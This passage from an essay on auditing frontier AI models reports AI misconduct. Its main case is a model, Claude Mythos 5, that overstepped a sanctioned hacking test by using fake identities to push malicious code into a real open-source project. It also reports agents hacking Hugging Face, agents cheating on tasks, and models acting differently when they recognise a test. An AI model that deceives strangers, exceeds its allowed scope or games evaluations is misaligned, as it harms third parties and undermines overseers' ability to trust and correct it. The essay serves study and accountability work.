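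In a related case study, Ojewale, Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian tested maths and the ability to follow instructions in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. The study gives a reason to distrust a safety test run only in English, although it provides no direct evidence about safety. It also shifts the emphasis of the original argument by calling for better tools for performance analysis, a stage that already had plenty of tools.

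### The Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models hacking challenges in simulated networks. Claude Mythos 5, made by the US company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It used fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and says investigators found no real-world harm.

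AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the incident doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The audit was also unusual because it began as a test of the models' capabilities and became an investigation of one model's actions. But the case is well documented and involves every stage of an audit that the study describes.

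Nobody had been looking for this harm. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began, through general monitoring they had not built for the test. An outside developer ran the model's code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

AISI then searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. After four incidents involving Claude models, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. AISI had never seen this behaviour before, so an incident database could hardly have helped. For frontier models, harms discovery seems to depend more on searching logs, which outsiders usually don't have.

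P2, the civil society auditor, asked "What are we auditing for?", and that question had no clear answer here either. AISI had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that they needed this instruction after alignment training, which is meant to make models act as intended. Afterwards AISI judged the actions against the intended scope of the test, and GitHub confirmed that some of them broke its terms of service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs and examines what they revealed about the model's alignment.

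In the run that Anthropic examined most closely, the instructions had also wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Bot Mutiny reports that, partly for this reason, Anthropic considered the overreach somewhat less severe than in an earlier incident. A shared standard would have to specify how far a faulty task excuses a model's overreach.

Unlike in most of the audits in the study, the developer needed access from the auditor, because AISI had run the test and held the transcripts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group could see redacted ones. AISI's researchers could also read the full chain of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a task) for all the models they studied.

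The researchers used this access to test whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue with simulated responses in place of the internet. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. Yet when they asked it directly about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. Six of the seven models in this experiment, from Anthropic and OpenAI, showed a similar gap. An auditor who relied on questioning the models would have missed the problem.

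The results also reached the public. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, and contacted GitHub and other affected parties. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and Anthropic's assessment came out on the same day in October. This was a much better outcome than one participant in the interview study described, who said that the target of an audit had blocked publication.

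AISI and Anthropic both responded voluntarily. AISI said it would add live monitoring and tighter network controls, and committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its own containment and monitoring, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

In September the company also declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI kept some access, since its October experiments included newer Claude models. But a company that can refuse a test, whatever its reasons, is not being held accountable in the sense Ojewale and colleagues use.

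### Who sets the scope?

Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the field's independence. Miranda Bogen's distinction between an assessment's scope and its independence is useful here because assessors can be free to reach any conclusion and still have little say over what they assess.

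One example is an inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI chose which dates the inquiry covered, and the inquiry did not cover earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes.

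The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited METR back twice after the team raised questions about the data, and the second time gave them a more complete set of transcripts. METR could therefore get more evidence when it complained that some was missing, but it could not tell readers whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate, which matters most for accountability. HireVue's control over the audit of its hiring software raised the same problem, though METR at least published the limits on its work.

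AISI's investigation had a different weakness. AISI was independent of Anthropic, but it had designed the test, and it said that some of its choices had helped make the behaviour possible. The October investigation dealt only with the models' part in the incident. AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which seems a sensible remedy if METR can examine the test as well as the model.

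Gray Swan, a security startup, chooses its own scope. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publicly records safety tests that its researchers write and run on new models. By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The tracker also has downloadable data and press kits, which help fill the gap in audit communication, where the study found only two tools for visualising datasets.

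The tracker is limited because a benchmark measures behaviour on set tasks and can't show what a company knew before release or whether its internal controls worked. Gray Swan also sells security products for AI systems, so readers have reason to check its published policy on independence.

### Access or advocacy?

People who audit frontier models might reply that they mainly need deeper access and better measurement, not advocacy tools. In the Mythos 5 incident, the maintainer already knew about the suspicious code, and AISI contacted other affected parties itself. When a danger has not yet hurt anyone, as with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, there are no victims to organise.

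The case for deeper access is strong. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They recommended giving auditors information about how the developer built and deployed the model, and access to its internal workings so that they can look for hidden faults and run stronger attacks. AISI had more than black-box access, but less than Casper and colleagues recommended. Its researchers suspected that Anthropic's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the detailed information about the training needed to check.

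The journalist P7's warning about inside access still applies, because a company can choose what it shows the people it lets in. Outputs were also enough for the maintainer to reject the code. But an auditor can't tell from outputs alone whether a developer fixed the cause or only trained its next model to behave well in tests.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, bases audits on deep and secure access to non-public information. Security matters because a leak could give thieves a model or its secrets. The proposal describes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited review to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

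METR has already tried a modest form of secure access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the danger that a Claude model might undermine human control, so METR could comment on both the argument and the redactions. The public still could not see the withheld passages, but no longer had to rely on Anthropic's word alone that there was good reason to withhold them.

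This contradicts the study less than it first seems to. Deeper access depends largely on transparency infrastructure, which Ojewale and colleagues list among the stages that are crucial to accountability but have few tools. Someone also still has to secure the access. Anthropic's refusal to submit a model to AISI was not a technical problem that a better interface would have solved.

### Can auditors measure the risk?

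Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's inquiry at OpenAI, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught their models to game those benchmarks.

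The follow-up to the Mythos 5 incident supports this worry. Anthropic replayed the incident with newer models, including Mythos 5.1, and found that they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny. But in another Anthropic assessment, described by eWeek, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, versus roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5.1 often went ahead with an attack in situations where it said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people.

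These results are compatible because the tests differed. The starting point alone can matter a lot. In Anthropic's replays from early points in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, it stopped 2% of the time, and 5% after an edit showing that the developers were real. An auditor who reported just one of these figures could make the same model look easy or almost impossible to correct.

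The two organisations also differ on why newer models did better. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI says the models may have behaved well because they recognised a test, as XenoSpectrum explains in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for the results to be reliable. Few of the study's hiring or welfare audits would have faced this difficulty. A program that scores job applicants doesn't recognise an audit and behave better, although its maker might tune it to pass a known test.

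Audits are still worthwhile under Cotra's argument, but measurement should improve before anyone puts much weight on one that finds no problems. AISI found the incident without a settled science of loss of control, and people can object to a model deceiving a stranger without one.

Better measurement may also require some secrecy, which conflicts with the study's preference for open-source tools. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and many of the practitioners Harvey and colleagues interviewed shared this concern. Publishing some tests might also help criminals, since a good set of questions about making a weapon could show a novice what to learn.

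But outsiders can't easily tell whether a hidden test is valid. Developers and testers could publish the method, sample items and results, and let an independent reviewer inspect the rest on terms like those METR had for Anthropic's unredacted report. Openness is still a better default for software that collects or cleans data, because such software contains no answers for a model to memorise.

### Reporting flaws and the law

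Access for a few chosen evaluators does not help someone who finds a flaw by chance. In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a standard form for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI, disclosure programmes run by developers with legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to pass each report on to every company whose model might have the same flaw. AISI's finding that models from two companies shared the gap between words and actions is a good argument for passing reports on. Ojewale's participants wanted legal protection for scraping, and the 2025 proposal would extend that protection to people who test chatbots and agents.

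Current law requires less than these proposals would. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 also agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one that has already proved safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta declined to sign the code that year.

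California's frontier AI law, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Much still depends on how officials apply these laws. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's choices will affect policy well beyond the state.

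California also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these mainly by death, injury, or a model's deception of its own developer. In the Mythos 5 incident, nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger, so Anthropic probably would not have had to report it.
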